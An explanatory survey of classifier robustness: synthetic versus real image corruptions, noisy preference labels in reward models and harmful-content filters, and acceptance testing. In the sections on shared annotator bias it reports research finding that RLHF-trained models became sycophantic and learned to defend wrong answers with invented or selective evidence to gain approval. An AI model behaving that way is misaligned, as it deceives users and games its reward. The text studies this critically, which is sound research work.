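A classifier can pass every test with random noise and still fail against an attack too faint to see. For example, a linear classifier might add up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and give an image a score of 5, where any score above zero is correct. If random noise moves each pixel up or down by 0.01, the score typically changes by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, and a fall of more than 5 is extremely unlikely. An attacker who also moves each pixel by 0.01, but always in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by 100, to −95.

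Training a classifier to resist attacks does not guarantee that it will handle ordinary damage either. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and trains on the result. It typically limits the change to 4 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel, and fog changes most pixels by far more. In the AugMix experiments, adversarial training lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C only from 29.0% to 27.2%, while AugMix lowered it to 12.5%. Adversarial training also raised the error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%, and it typically makes training take about ten times as long.

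Robustness to attacks and robustness to ordinary corruptions overlap for very small changes. Adversarial training cut the rate at which predictions flipped between nearly identical video frames from 4.3% to 2.2%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already learned to bypass, also made predictions much steadier under ordinary small changes.

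## Whether tests with artificial corruptions predict performance on real ones

The methods for corrupted inputs got their reputation mostly from results on ImageNet-C, where a computer program adds the blur, noise and fog. Artificial corruptions are easy to produce, and the tester knows the true class and can change one thing at a time. But a clinic needs to know how a classifier will handle blur from its own camera, and real corruption often comes with other changes, such as different patients.

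### The dispute of 2020

In 2020, two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether gains on artificial corruptions carry over to real images, largely because they tested on different real images.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. A classifier that is more accurate on the standard test usually does better on every other test too, so they first removed this effect. They fitted a curve through the results of 78 ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on a new test from accuracy on the standard one, and defined

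effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy predicted by the curve

If ordinary networks that score 76% on the standard test usually score 63% on the new one, a network that scores 76% on the standard test and 66% on the new one has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

Effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected by imitating the original procedure. Training on far more data was the main thing that helped, but even in the best case it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

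However, none of the study's real test sets was a collection of foggy, noisy or blurred pictures. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, and the others contained objects in unusual scenes, neighbouring video frames, and images that an earlier network had misclassified. The study is good evidence that ImageNet-C does not measure robustness in general, but it provides little evidence about whether ImageNet-C predicts performance on real fog, noise or blur.

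Hendrycks and colleagues did test real damage, with 1,000 blurry photographs from the website Flickr. These are the error rates of a ResNet-50 in per cent:

| Training | Artificial blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 58.7 |
| With speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| Pretraining on ten times more data | 59 | 54.8 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
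| Adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |

The methods rank in almost the same order in both columns, and the one reversal, between AugMix and DeepAugment, is far too small to be meaningful with 1,000 photographs. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error rate by 20 percentage points on artificial blur but only 7 on real blur. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different images, but a developer who saw only the artificial results would greatly overestimate the gain on real blur.

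### Gains that depend on resemblance

The gains may be smaller because the training distortions resemble the artificial test more than real damage. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied this resemblance in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. For example, AugMix leaves out blur, but its averaging of shifted copies of an image produces something close to motion blur.

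One study described each distortion by the average change it causes in a network's internal features. For each of 512 combinations of simple training distortions, it measured the distance from a test corruption to the nearest of 100,000 distortions sampled from that combination. The smaller the distance, the lower the error on that corruption tended to be, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. A few similar training images were enough to keep the error low. When the training images were a mix of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of them contained it.

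Mintun's group then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. From 30 new corruptions they picked the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns, and set the severity so that an ordinary network found both benchmarks about equally hard. The table gives error rates in per cent:

| Training of a ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
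| Noise in patches | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

On the new corruptions, the advantage from training with patches of noise fell from 8.8 points to 1.1. DeepAugment and AugMix together kept 9.4 of their 17.1 points, so training on varied distortions does improve robustness more generally. Their gain varied widely around that average, with the error falling by 31 points on one wave pattern and by 2.4 on one kind of sparkle. Networks made robust by pretraining or by their design showed no consistent loss on the new corruptions.

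Mintun and colleagues suggest that resemblance also explains the 2020 dispute, and that robustness carries over from artificial to real corruptions when the network represents the two similarly. They did not test this on real images.

### Street scenes in real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared artificial and real corruptions directly. They tested models on semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The score for a class is the number of pixels that are in the class according to both the prediction and the truth, divided by the number that are in it according to at least one of them. If a model marks 100 pixels as car, 90 really are car, and 80 are in both groups, the score is 80/110, or 73%. The final score is the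 average over all classes.

All the models had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. For the artificial test, Agnihotri's group applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes images at severity 3 of 5. For the real one, they used ACDC, a collection of similar scenes photographed at night and in rain, snow and fog. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that the better of two models on the artificial test is also better on the real one (guessing would give 50%), assuming that the scores follow a joint normal distribution.

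| Artificial test | Real test | Correlation | Same model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Agnihotri's group concludes that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones "for relative analysis", and that researchers therefore don't need to photograph bad weather. The first row gives this some support. Someone with thirty models could use the average over artificial corruptions to discard the worst ones.

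The conclusion does not hold for fog and night, where the artificial test predicts real performance little better than chance. For night, this is probably because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter rather than darker. The estimates are also uncertain, because the study covers only about 26 combinations of network designs on Cityscapes. If each counts as one independent observation, the 95% interval for the correlation between brightness and night runs from −0.13 to 0.60. Many of the designs share components, so the real uncertainty is larger.

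Even the 0.759 may overstate how much the artificial corruptions help predict performance in bad weather. Newer segmentation models tend to be better in all conditions, and the study, unlike that of Taori and colleagues, did not correct for accuracy on clean images. Ranking the models on clean street scenes might have predicted their order in bad weather nearly as well.

A developer also cannot judge by eye which artificial corruption will predict performance on real ones. The artificial snow looks unlike real snow but has the highest correlation in the table, and artificial frost predicts the order in real fog better than artificial fog does.

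The same group repeats the claim in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark that also covers 61 object detectors. It tests the detectors only on artificial corruptions, so the claim about detectors assumes that they behave like segmentation models.

### Rankings and error rates

A high correlation can support the choice between two models. It cannot tell a buyer how often the chosen model will fail, because a correlation does not change if every real error rate is higher by the same amount or twice as large. The error rates in this example are invented:

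| Model | Artificial fog | Real fog in town X | Real fog in town Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% | 40% |
| B | 14% | 16% | 48% |
| C | 18% | 20% | 56% |

The correlation between results on artificial fog and real fog is exactly 1 in both towns, and A is the best model in both. But a buyer who can accept an error rate of up to 15% could use A in town X and not in town Y. The buyer could learn this only by testing A on photographs of real fog from each town.

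Real photographs of fog from one town would also make the artificial test more useful there. A developer could test several models on both the photographs and the artificial fog, fit a line that predicts real error from artificial error (in town Y, twice the artificial error plus 20 points), and apply it to a new model. The developer would need to recheck the line whenever the camera or the kind of model changed.

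### LAION-C

ImageNet-C also no longer tests a model on new kinds of corruption if the model was trained on images from the web. In LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, Li and colleagues easily found examples that resemble every group of ImageNet-C corruptions.

Their replacement, LAION-C, has six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each small tile of the image with another picture of similar colour.
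- **Glitched** shifts horizontal strips and separates the colours.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** pastes patches of other images over it.
- **Luminance checkerboard** changes the brightness of alternate squares.

The images show 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Each distortion has five levels, and at the highest level either people or a standard vision transformer does no better than chance. Li's group tested 58 models and 19 students. In a darkened laboratory, the students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class.

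The best models and the best people did about equally well on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people did better at the strongest level of vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on the other three distortions. Only a few years earlier, people had been much better than any network at recognising distorted images.

The comparison is not perfectly even. It compares the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people, and the people had little time. But the 11,400 trials come to 600 per person, or about 20 for each distortion and level if spread evenly, so some luck must have helped the best human scores. Models and people also made mistakes on different images, which suggests that the models succeed in other ways, perhaps partly by using the background.

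LAION-C's distortions leave enough information to recognise the object. After Li's group trained one model on 336,000 images with the same six distortions, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The improvement also means that LAION-C will stop testing models on unfamiliar distortions as soon as developers train on similar ones, as happened with ImageNet-C.

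The LAION-C study does not compare its scores with accuracy on real damaged photographs, so whether they predict performance in real use is an open question. A model that recognises a dog behind pasted stickers can evidently combine scattered clues, which might help when dirt covers part of a lens, though this is a guess. In a clinic, patients benefit from a model that handles blurred retinal images well, even if it does so because it saw a million blurred pictures in training. LAION-C is more relevant to damage that nobody foresaw. A poor score on it is a reason for caution, but even a very good score does not give an error rate for a particular camera.

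### Evidence from roads, cameras and scanners

Part of the Mannheim group behind the street-scene study has since taken a more cautious view. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) tested programs that work out a car's path from video. These are not classifiers, but they must work in the same weather. With simple image filters such as blur and added noise, DPVO had a smaller error than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 comparisons. With corruptions that take the depth of the scene into account, DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33. A developer choosing between the two would therefore have picked a different program depending on the type of artificial corruption used.

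On real recordings, DROID-SLAM had a lower error than DPVO in rain and on a winter morning, as a test that combined two corruptions had predicted. For evening light, the same kind of test gave DROID-SLAM an error 5.5 metres lower, but on the real recording DPVO's error was 10.9 metres lower. Two correct predictions out of three is weak evidence for or against such tests, since random guessing would get at least two right half of the time. The real recordings also came from different routes, and which program did better depended on the route even in clean video. Thomas and colleagues recommend artificial corruptions for diagnosis, "not as calibrated forecasts of deployment error".

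Their results also undermine the severity scale, because DROID-SLAM's error was larger in the lightest artificial rain (112 metres) than in the heaviest (88 metres). *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that the same nominal level of damage may affect models differently. To make its levels realistic, *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until two measures of appearance for each fall within the range of real weather photographs. According to its documentation, this does not show whether rankings carry over to real weather. The snow results in the street-scene study suggest that a close visual match may not even be necessary.

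Another approach is to corrupt images with a real camera. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes ImageNet-ES, a set of photographs of pictures on a monitor, taken with different camera settings and with the lights on or off. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) extended this to 192,000 test images. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the newer set shows printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, with 27 combinations of sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The longest exposure is 250 times the shortest. Choosing camera settings to suit the model and the scene raised accuracy considerably without changing the model, and the best images for a model were not the ones that suit people best. A tester who removes "bad" photographs by eye may therefore remove the wrong ones. The noise and exposure in these sets are real, but the scenes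 are flat, still pictures, so they contain no fog or moving objects.

Changing the equipment that takes the images can barely affect a classifier's performance or more than halve its score. In the shopfront photographs of Hendrycks and colleagues, an older camera raised the error rate only from 27.2% to 28.6%. Microscope scanners, which turn tissue slides into digital images, had a much larger effect in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021). The study measured how well programs find dividing cells in breast cancer tissue, using F1, which is twice the number of correct detections divided by that number plus all false alarms and misses. Programs trained on images from the same scanner as the test images averaged 0.683, and programs trained on images from one other scanner averaged 0.325. A standard measure of how much the images from two scanners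 differ did not predict the loss.

Large models pretrained on tissue images have reduced this problem but not removed it. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that their outputs still depend on the scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same slides were scanned on different scanners. The area under the ROC curve hardly changed, but the predicted probabilities shifted, and larger models were not reliably more robust.

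A clinic acts on whether a cell's score reaches a threshold. If a new scanner lowers every score by the same amount, fewer cells reach the threshold, even though the order of the cells and the area under the curve stay the same. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) used 4,435 cells from three scanners. They trained networks on two scanners, set the threshold on those two, and tested on the third. A small network trained to imitate a large model ranked the cells better than one trained on the experts' labels, but its F1 of 0.725 was not reliably better than the other network's 0.711. On one scanner, the imitating network classified 21% of the cells as dividing, when 35% were.

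Much of this loss was easy to repair. Choosing a new threshold with the new scanner's labels raised F1 to 0.762. Shifting the scores until they agreed with the large model on unlabelled cells worked equally well, and doing so with only about five images worked nearly as well. But a threshold chosen from the labels of a single image gave only 0.646, worse than keeping the old one. The large model reached 0.814, so the threshold was only part of the problem.

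### What a test set should contain

A useful test set starts with real images taken where people will use the classifier, with the same equipment. For an eye clinic, this means photographs of consecutive patients, including poor-quality photographs, because the error rate depends on the mixture of sharp, blurred and dark images. The tester should keep the classifier's threshold fixed and count missed cases, false alarms and rejected photographs separately.

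Some of the images should come in pairs that show the same subject under different conditions. In Gao and colleagues' data, each scanner had its own patients, so differences in the tissue may explain part of the results. *SCORPION* (2025) avoids this with 480 regions of tissue, each scanned on five devices. A clinic could photograph the same eyes with its old and new cameras, or keep the blurred first attempt when a nurse has to repeat a photograph.

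Comparing sharp and blurred photographs of the same eyes also takes fewer patients than comparing photographs of different eyes with the same precision. Suppose a classifier gets only the sharp photograph right for 14 of 200 eyes and only the blurred one right for 4. Blur then lowers its accuracy by five percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1 points. If the 200 sharp and 200 blurred photographs came from different eyes, with error rates of 10% and 15%, the standard error would be 3.3 points.

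The labels should come from the better photograph of each pair or from a separate examination, so that the grader does not miss the same faint lesion as the classifier.

The clinic also has to add cases of severe disease and report them separately. With 100 diseased eyes per type of damage and a detection rate of 90%, the margin of error is still about six percentage points.

Artificial corruptions can cover problems missing from the real test data, such as a kind of sensor failure the clinic has not yet had. Some should be unlike the distortions used in training. If the test set has both real and artificial blur, the tester can check whether the candidate models rank in the same order on both before trusting artificial versions of other corruptions.

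## Noisy labels in reward models and harmful-content classifiers

Many of the labels that developers use to make language models safer record which answer a person liked or whether a person found a request harmful. A later examination can't settle whether such a label is correct, as it usually can for an eye photograph. Two kinds of classifier learn from these labels. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to give answers that score highly. A harmful-content filter labels requests and answers as safe or harmful, so that the system can block harmful ones.

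### How often annotators agree

To collect preference labels, a company shows an annotator two answers to the same request and asks which is better. Two annotators who guessed at random would agree about half the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that paid labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons between summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 73% agreement among the contractors who compared answers. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on which answer is more helpful and 86% on which is less harmful. The lowest of these figures, about 63%, is the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes the company's widely used HH dataset.

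These agreement figures give a rough estimate of how often annotators are wrong. If every pair has one right answer and two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 72% then means that each is wrong 17% of the time. For the HH data, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 25% if the researchers had the same error rate, and 37% if the researchers were always right.

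In the summary data, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If mistakes were independent and occurred at a rate of 17%, agreement would have risen to 78%, so much of the disagreement looks random. But this calculation cannot reveal mistakes that labellers and researchers share, because these raise agreement.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates noise rates of 1.4% for the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH and 48% for SHP. Labels that were wrong 48% of the time would be nearly worthless. The estimates vary so widely that they may reflect the method of flagging errors as well as the quality of the labels.

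### The Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The Bradley–Terry loss is the usual cross-entropy, −ln P(recorded choice).

Suppose a reward model scores response A at 2 and response B at 0.5, which gives A an 82% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator meant to choose A but clicked B by mistake. The gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.18 for the correct label, which widens the gap, and 0.82 for the flipped label, which narrows it.

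Randomly flipping labels at rate ε changes the probability that the better answer is recorded as preferred from p to ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With 20% flips, 82% becomes 69%, and the difference in scores that best fits many comparisons falls from 1.5 to 0.8. The better answer still has the higher score as long as ε is below 50%, but with 20% flips the best-fitting difference for a single pair cannot exceed 1.4, however much better one of the answers is.

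Reward models tolerate a good deal of random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3% to 75.7%. Training that rewards a model for matching a recorded answer shows a similar tolerance of wrong answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent mistake. In most settings, training with up to 30% wrong answers gave results close to those from training with correct ones. At higher error rates, Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong answers, while a Llama model got worse at 50%.

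### Correcting for a known flip rate

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference data without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with this score for each answer:

β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

β is a constant that controls how far the trained model may move from the starting one.

Two corrections use the flip rate ε. Here L is the ordinary loss:

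- **Conservative DPO (cDPO):** (1 − ε) × L(recorded choice) + ε × L(opposite choice)
- **Robust DPO (rDPO):** [(1 − ε) × L(recorded choice) − ε × L(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2ε)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced rDPO, which is the backward correction described earlier, applied to two classes with equal flip rates. For the pair with a score difference of 1.5 and a flip rate of 20%, the losses are:

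| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.50 |
| cDPO | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.68 |
| rDPO | −0.30 | 2.20 | 0.20 |

Of DPO, cDPO and rDPO, only rDPO has a loss that, averaged over random label flips, equals the loss on the correct label. If everyone prefers A but 20% of the labels are flipped, the best-fitting probability for A is 80% under DPO. Under cDPO with a smoothing rate of 20%, it falls to 68%, because cDPO moves the target further towards 50% than the flips already have.

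The correction does not recover the information lost to flipped labels. For models that are linear in fixed features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, or 2.8 times as many when the flip rate ε is 20% and 25 times as many when it is 40%.

The first experiment used artificial noise. GPT-2 Large, an early language model, learned to complete film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier determined the true preferences. With the preference labels flipped at random in 40% of the 10,000 training pairs, the average sentiment score after training was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO on the unflipped pairs also reached 0.99. This experiment is the most favourable case for rDPO, because the noise was exactly the kind it assumes.

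The other experiment used the HH data with its real, unknown noise. GPT-4 compared Llama-2-7B's answers with the ones annotators had chosen. The model's win rate improved on the starting model's by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. The gain from the correction is smaller here, and it is less certain because Chowdhury's group chose ε by accuracy on part of the test set. The best of the four values they tried was 10%, far below the estimates above, possibly because much of the disagreement in the HH data isn't random.

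### Symmetric losses for preferences

A symmetric loss avoids the need to know ε. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with the sigmoid loss, which is one minus the probability of the recorded choice. For two classes, this is the mean absolute error described earlier.

They also argue that unequal flip rates can be treated as equal, because swapping two answers reverses the label. Suppose the first answer shown is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators are always right about those but wrong half the time about the rest. After random swapping, the flip rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% in both directions. Swapping works for a habit of clicking on the first answer, but not for their own example, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. Such an annotator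 is wrong every time the older model's answer is better, and the proof requires flip rates below 50%.

Nishimori's group trained a Llama model with three billion parameters on 20,000 pairs from HH and 20,000 from UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, and flipped some of the pairs at random. GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting answers with reference answers. The table gives win rates in per cent:

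| Method | HH, no added flips | HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The ROPO loss combines the logarithmic and sigmoid losses. At the highest noise rate, the sigmoid loss improved results by 2.5 points on HH and 5 points on UltraFeedback. Unlike on the film reviews, rDPO did no better than DPO, even though it was given the rate of added label flips.

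The gains were much larger on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit is the correct choice. With 20% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss reached 85.6% accuracy and the ordinary loss 73.9%. The digit network had far more opportunity to memorise flipped labels, because it trained for a hundred epochs and the language models for one.

All the added noise in these experiments was random. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators make more mistakes when two answers are similar, and that their theory does not cover this. An alternative, Dr. DPO, weights the pairs unequally, but *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) notes that its extra parameter may need tuning for each dataset.

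### When annotators share a bias

Suppose an honest answer deserves a score 0.5 higher than a flattering one, but annotators add 1 to the score of any answer that agrees with the user. They then choose the flattering answer 62% of the time. The majority label is wrong, so even a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons would score the flattering answer higher.

The corrections worsen the bias towards flattery. With ε set to 20%, rDPO raises the fitted probability for the flattering answer from 62% to 70%, and the sigmoid loss raises it to 100%. The dataset's overall error rate might not reveal the problem, because few pairs set a flattering answer against an honest one.

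Human annotators do seem to have such biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer, and that annotators tend to choose longer answers. It also cites a 2025 finding that models trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, which raised human approval but barely changed how often the models were correct. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), four people relabelled pairs from the HH data without seeing the original labels and found that labels biased towards length or flattery were not uncommon.

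*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other is true. In the idealised case of unlimited data and a flexible reward model, annotators' average bias on these pairs determines whether training makes the language model more or less sycophantic. The paper conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did for the HH data.

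Replacing people with AI judges may increase the bias toward flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that people chose the more flattering of two answers about 50% of the time, while language models chose it about 75–85% of the time. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared answers using Anthropic's principles for its Claude models, which explicitly discourage flattery. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave flattery a positive weight.

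That reward model scored answers on a list of named behaviours, so its developers could require the weights of undesirable behaviours to be zero or negative. This safeguard works only for biases someone has thought to list. Removing a bias can also remove something useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where annotators preferred the longer answer.

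More votes do not correct a mistake that the voters share, so annotators need information the original voters lacked, such as a verified fact or the result of running code. Even then, some examples have no single right label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that AI annotation guided by human-verified examples matched verified preferences better than people or AI did alone, but that some preferences remained ill-defined or differed between people.

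### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In 2023, OpenAI researchers asked what happens when the annotator is less capable than the model it supervises, as people might be with future AI systems. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human annotator with a small language model:

1. Train the small model on correct labels, and let it label new examples.
2. Train a large model on those labels.
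3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling.

They measured the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

gap recovered = (large model on weak labels − small model) / (ceiling − small model)

If the small model is 60% accurate, the large one reaches 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the large model has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, large models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than half of the gap. Adding a confidence loss, which rewards the large model for keeping its own predictions when they differ from the weak labels, raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest model supervised the largest. But on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the large models recovered only about 10% of the gap with ordinary training, and almost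 never more than 20%.

The large student models copied some of their supervisors' errors, since they agreed with the weak labels more often than those labels were correct. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and then fell before it had seen all the training data once, so it was learning a pattern in the errors and not memorising repeated examples. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

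Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error while keeping the number of errors the same. The student became much more accurate than the labels when the wrong labels were random, but barely more accurate when it could easily reproduce the supervisor's errors. In an extreme test, they added the supervisor's answer to every question. The student then recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap with ordinary training and 4.6% with the confidence loss, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original tasks. Generalised cross-entropy, one of the robust losses, gave no improvement over cross-entropy on the weak labels.

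Theoretical work reached similar conclusions. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, in a regression model, that training on biased weak labels does not converge to the right answer even with unlimited data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, and advises against training the strong model for too long. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to complementary knowledge. A student can outperform its supervisor if each has learned things the other has not.

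Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether a strong model's gains over its weak supervisor carry over from one preference dataset to another. Models with one to two billion parameters supervised models with eight billion. On the dataset they trained on, Llama students trained in the ordinary way beat their supervisors by one to five percentage points, while Qwen students ranged from three points worse to 1.5 points better. On other datasets, the students' accuracy averaged 6.4 points below the ceiling, of which the weak labels caused only about 1.2 points. The rest of the gap remained when the strong model trained on the original labels, so the difference between datasets did more harm than the weak supervisor.

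Le and colleagues reduced the loss slightly with ANCHOR, a method that penalises changes to the student's internal representation of the answers. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. However, their "gold" labels are the preferences recorded in datasets such as HH, so a model that learns any bias common to all of these datasets scores higher on every test.

### Labels for harmful-content filters

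Annotators agree more often about harm, partly because most examples are plainly safe. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people gave the same label to 92.6% of 1,050 exchanges. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.66:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was about 78%, the rate at which two people would agree if each labelled a random 13% of the exchanges harmful. At those rates, when one person called an exchange harmful, the other agreed only about 70% of the time.

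Other safety datasets have similar problems. Annotators of *Aegis2.0* (2025) agreed about 74% of the time. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers. The paper estimates that a new group of human annotators might change 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels.

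Some errors arise when a label for one piece of text is applied to another. Aegis2.0's annotators labelled whole conversations, and its developers used the same majority vote as the label for the user's request. A harmless request that received a harmful answer could therefore count as harmful. The opposite case, a malicious request with a safe answer, accounted for most disagreements between request and answer labels in the 2026 study of exchanges. A filter that judged answers by the labels of their requests would raise many false alarms.

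Better labels have improved a filter slightly. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabeled borderline requests that a strong filter had misclassified, taken from the public safety dataset WildGuardMix. Agreement between the annotators was only moderate (kappa 0.55), but training on their combined labels instead of the original ones still raised a filter's average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. F1 does not show whether the filter missed fewer harmful requests or raised fewer false alarms.

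Wrong labels in a test set distort both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. *GLiGuard* (2026) inspected its own filter's false alarms and found that a notable portion were requests that the benchmark arguably should have labelled harmful. The distortion can be larger for the miss rate because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a filter misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. Annotators label 10% of the harmful requests safe and 1% of the safe ones harmful, independently of the filter's mistakes. The test then gives a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, close to the true 2%, but a miss rate of 25% instead of 10%. About two thirds of the apparent misses are safe requests with wrong labels.

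If the filter learned from the same annotators' labels, the test can instead undercount the filter's misses. The annotators in this example labelled 50 of the 500 harmful requests as safe. A filter that missed the same 50 and caught the other 450 would miss 10% of harmful requests, but the test would show no misses.

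## Testing a classifier before a safety-relevant use

A classifier with a good benchmark score can still be unsafe in a particular clinic, because the clinic has different cameras and patients and some errors do more harm there than others. Before using the classifier, the clinic needs an acceptance test, which has four steps:

1. State which errors do harm. In eye screening, a missed case of proliferative disease can cost a patient's sight, a false alarm costs an unnecessary appointment, and a refused photograph costs a second visit.
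2. Set a limit for each kind of error, and work out how many cases it takes to show that the classifier meets it.
3. Build a test set from consecutive patients at the place of use, and add extra cases of severe disease. At least two experts grade each case without seeing the classifier's answer, then settle their disagreements.
4. Freeze the classifier and its threshold, run the test once, and report the errors for each class and condition, such as proliferative disease in blurred photographs.

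People have to set the limits before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to accept whatever the classifier achieved. Repeated attempts also weaken a test. If a classifier just over the limit has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who tries ten such versions has about a 40% chance of at least one passing, provided their results are independent.

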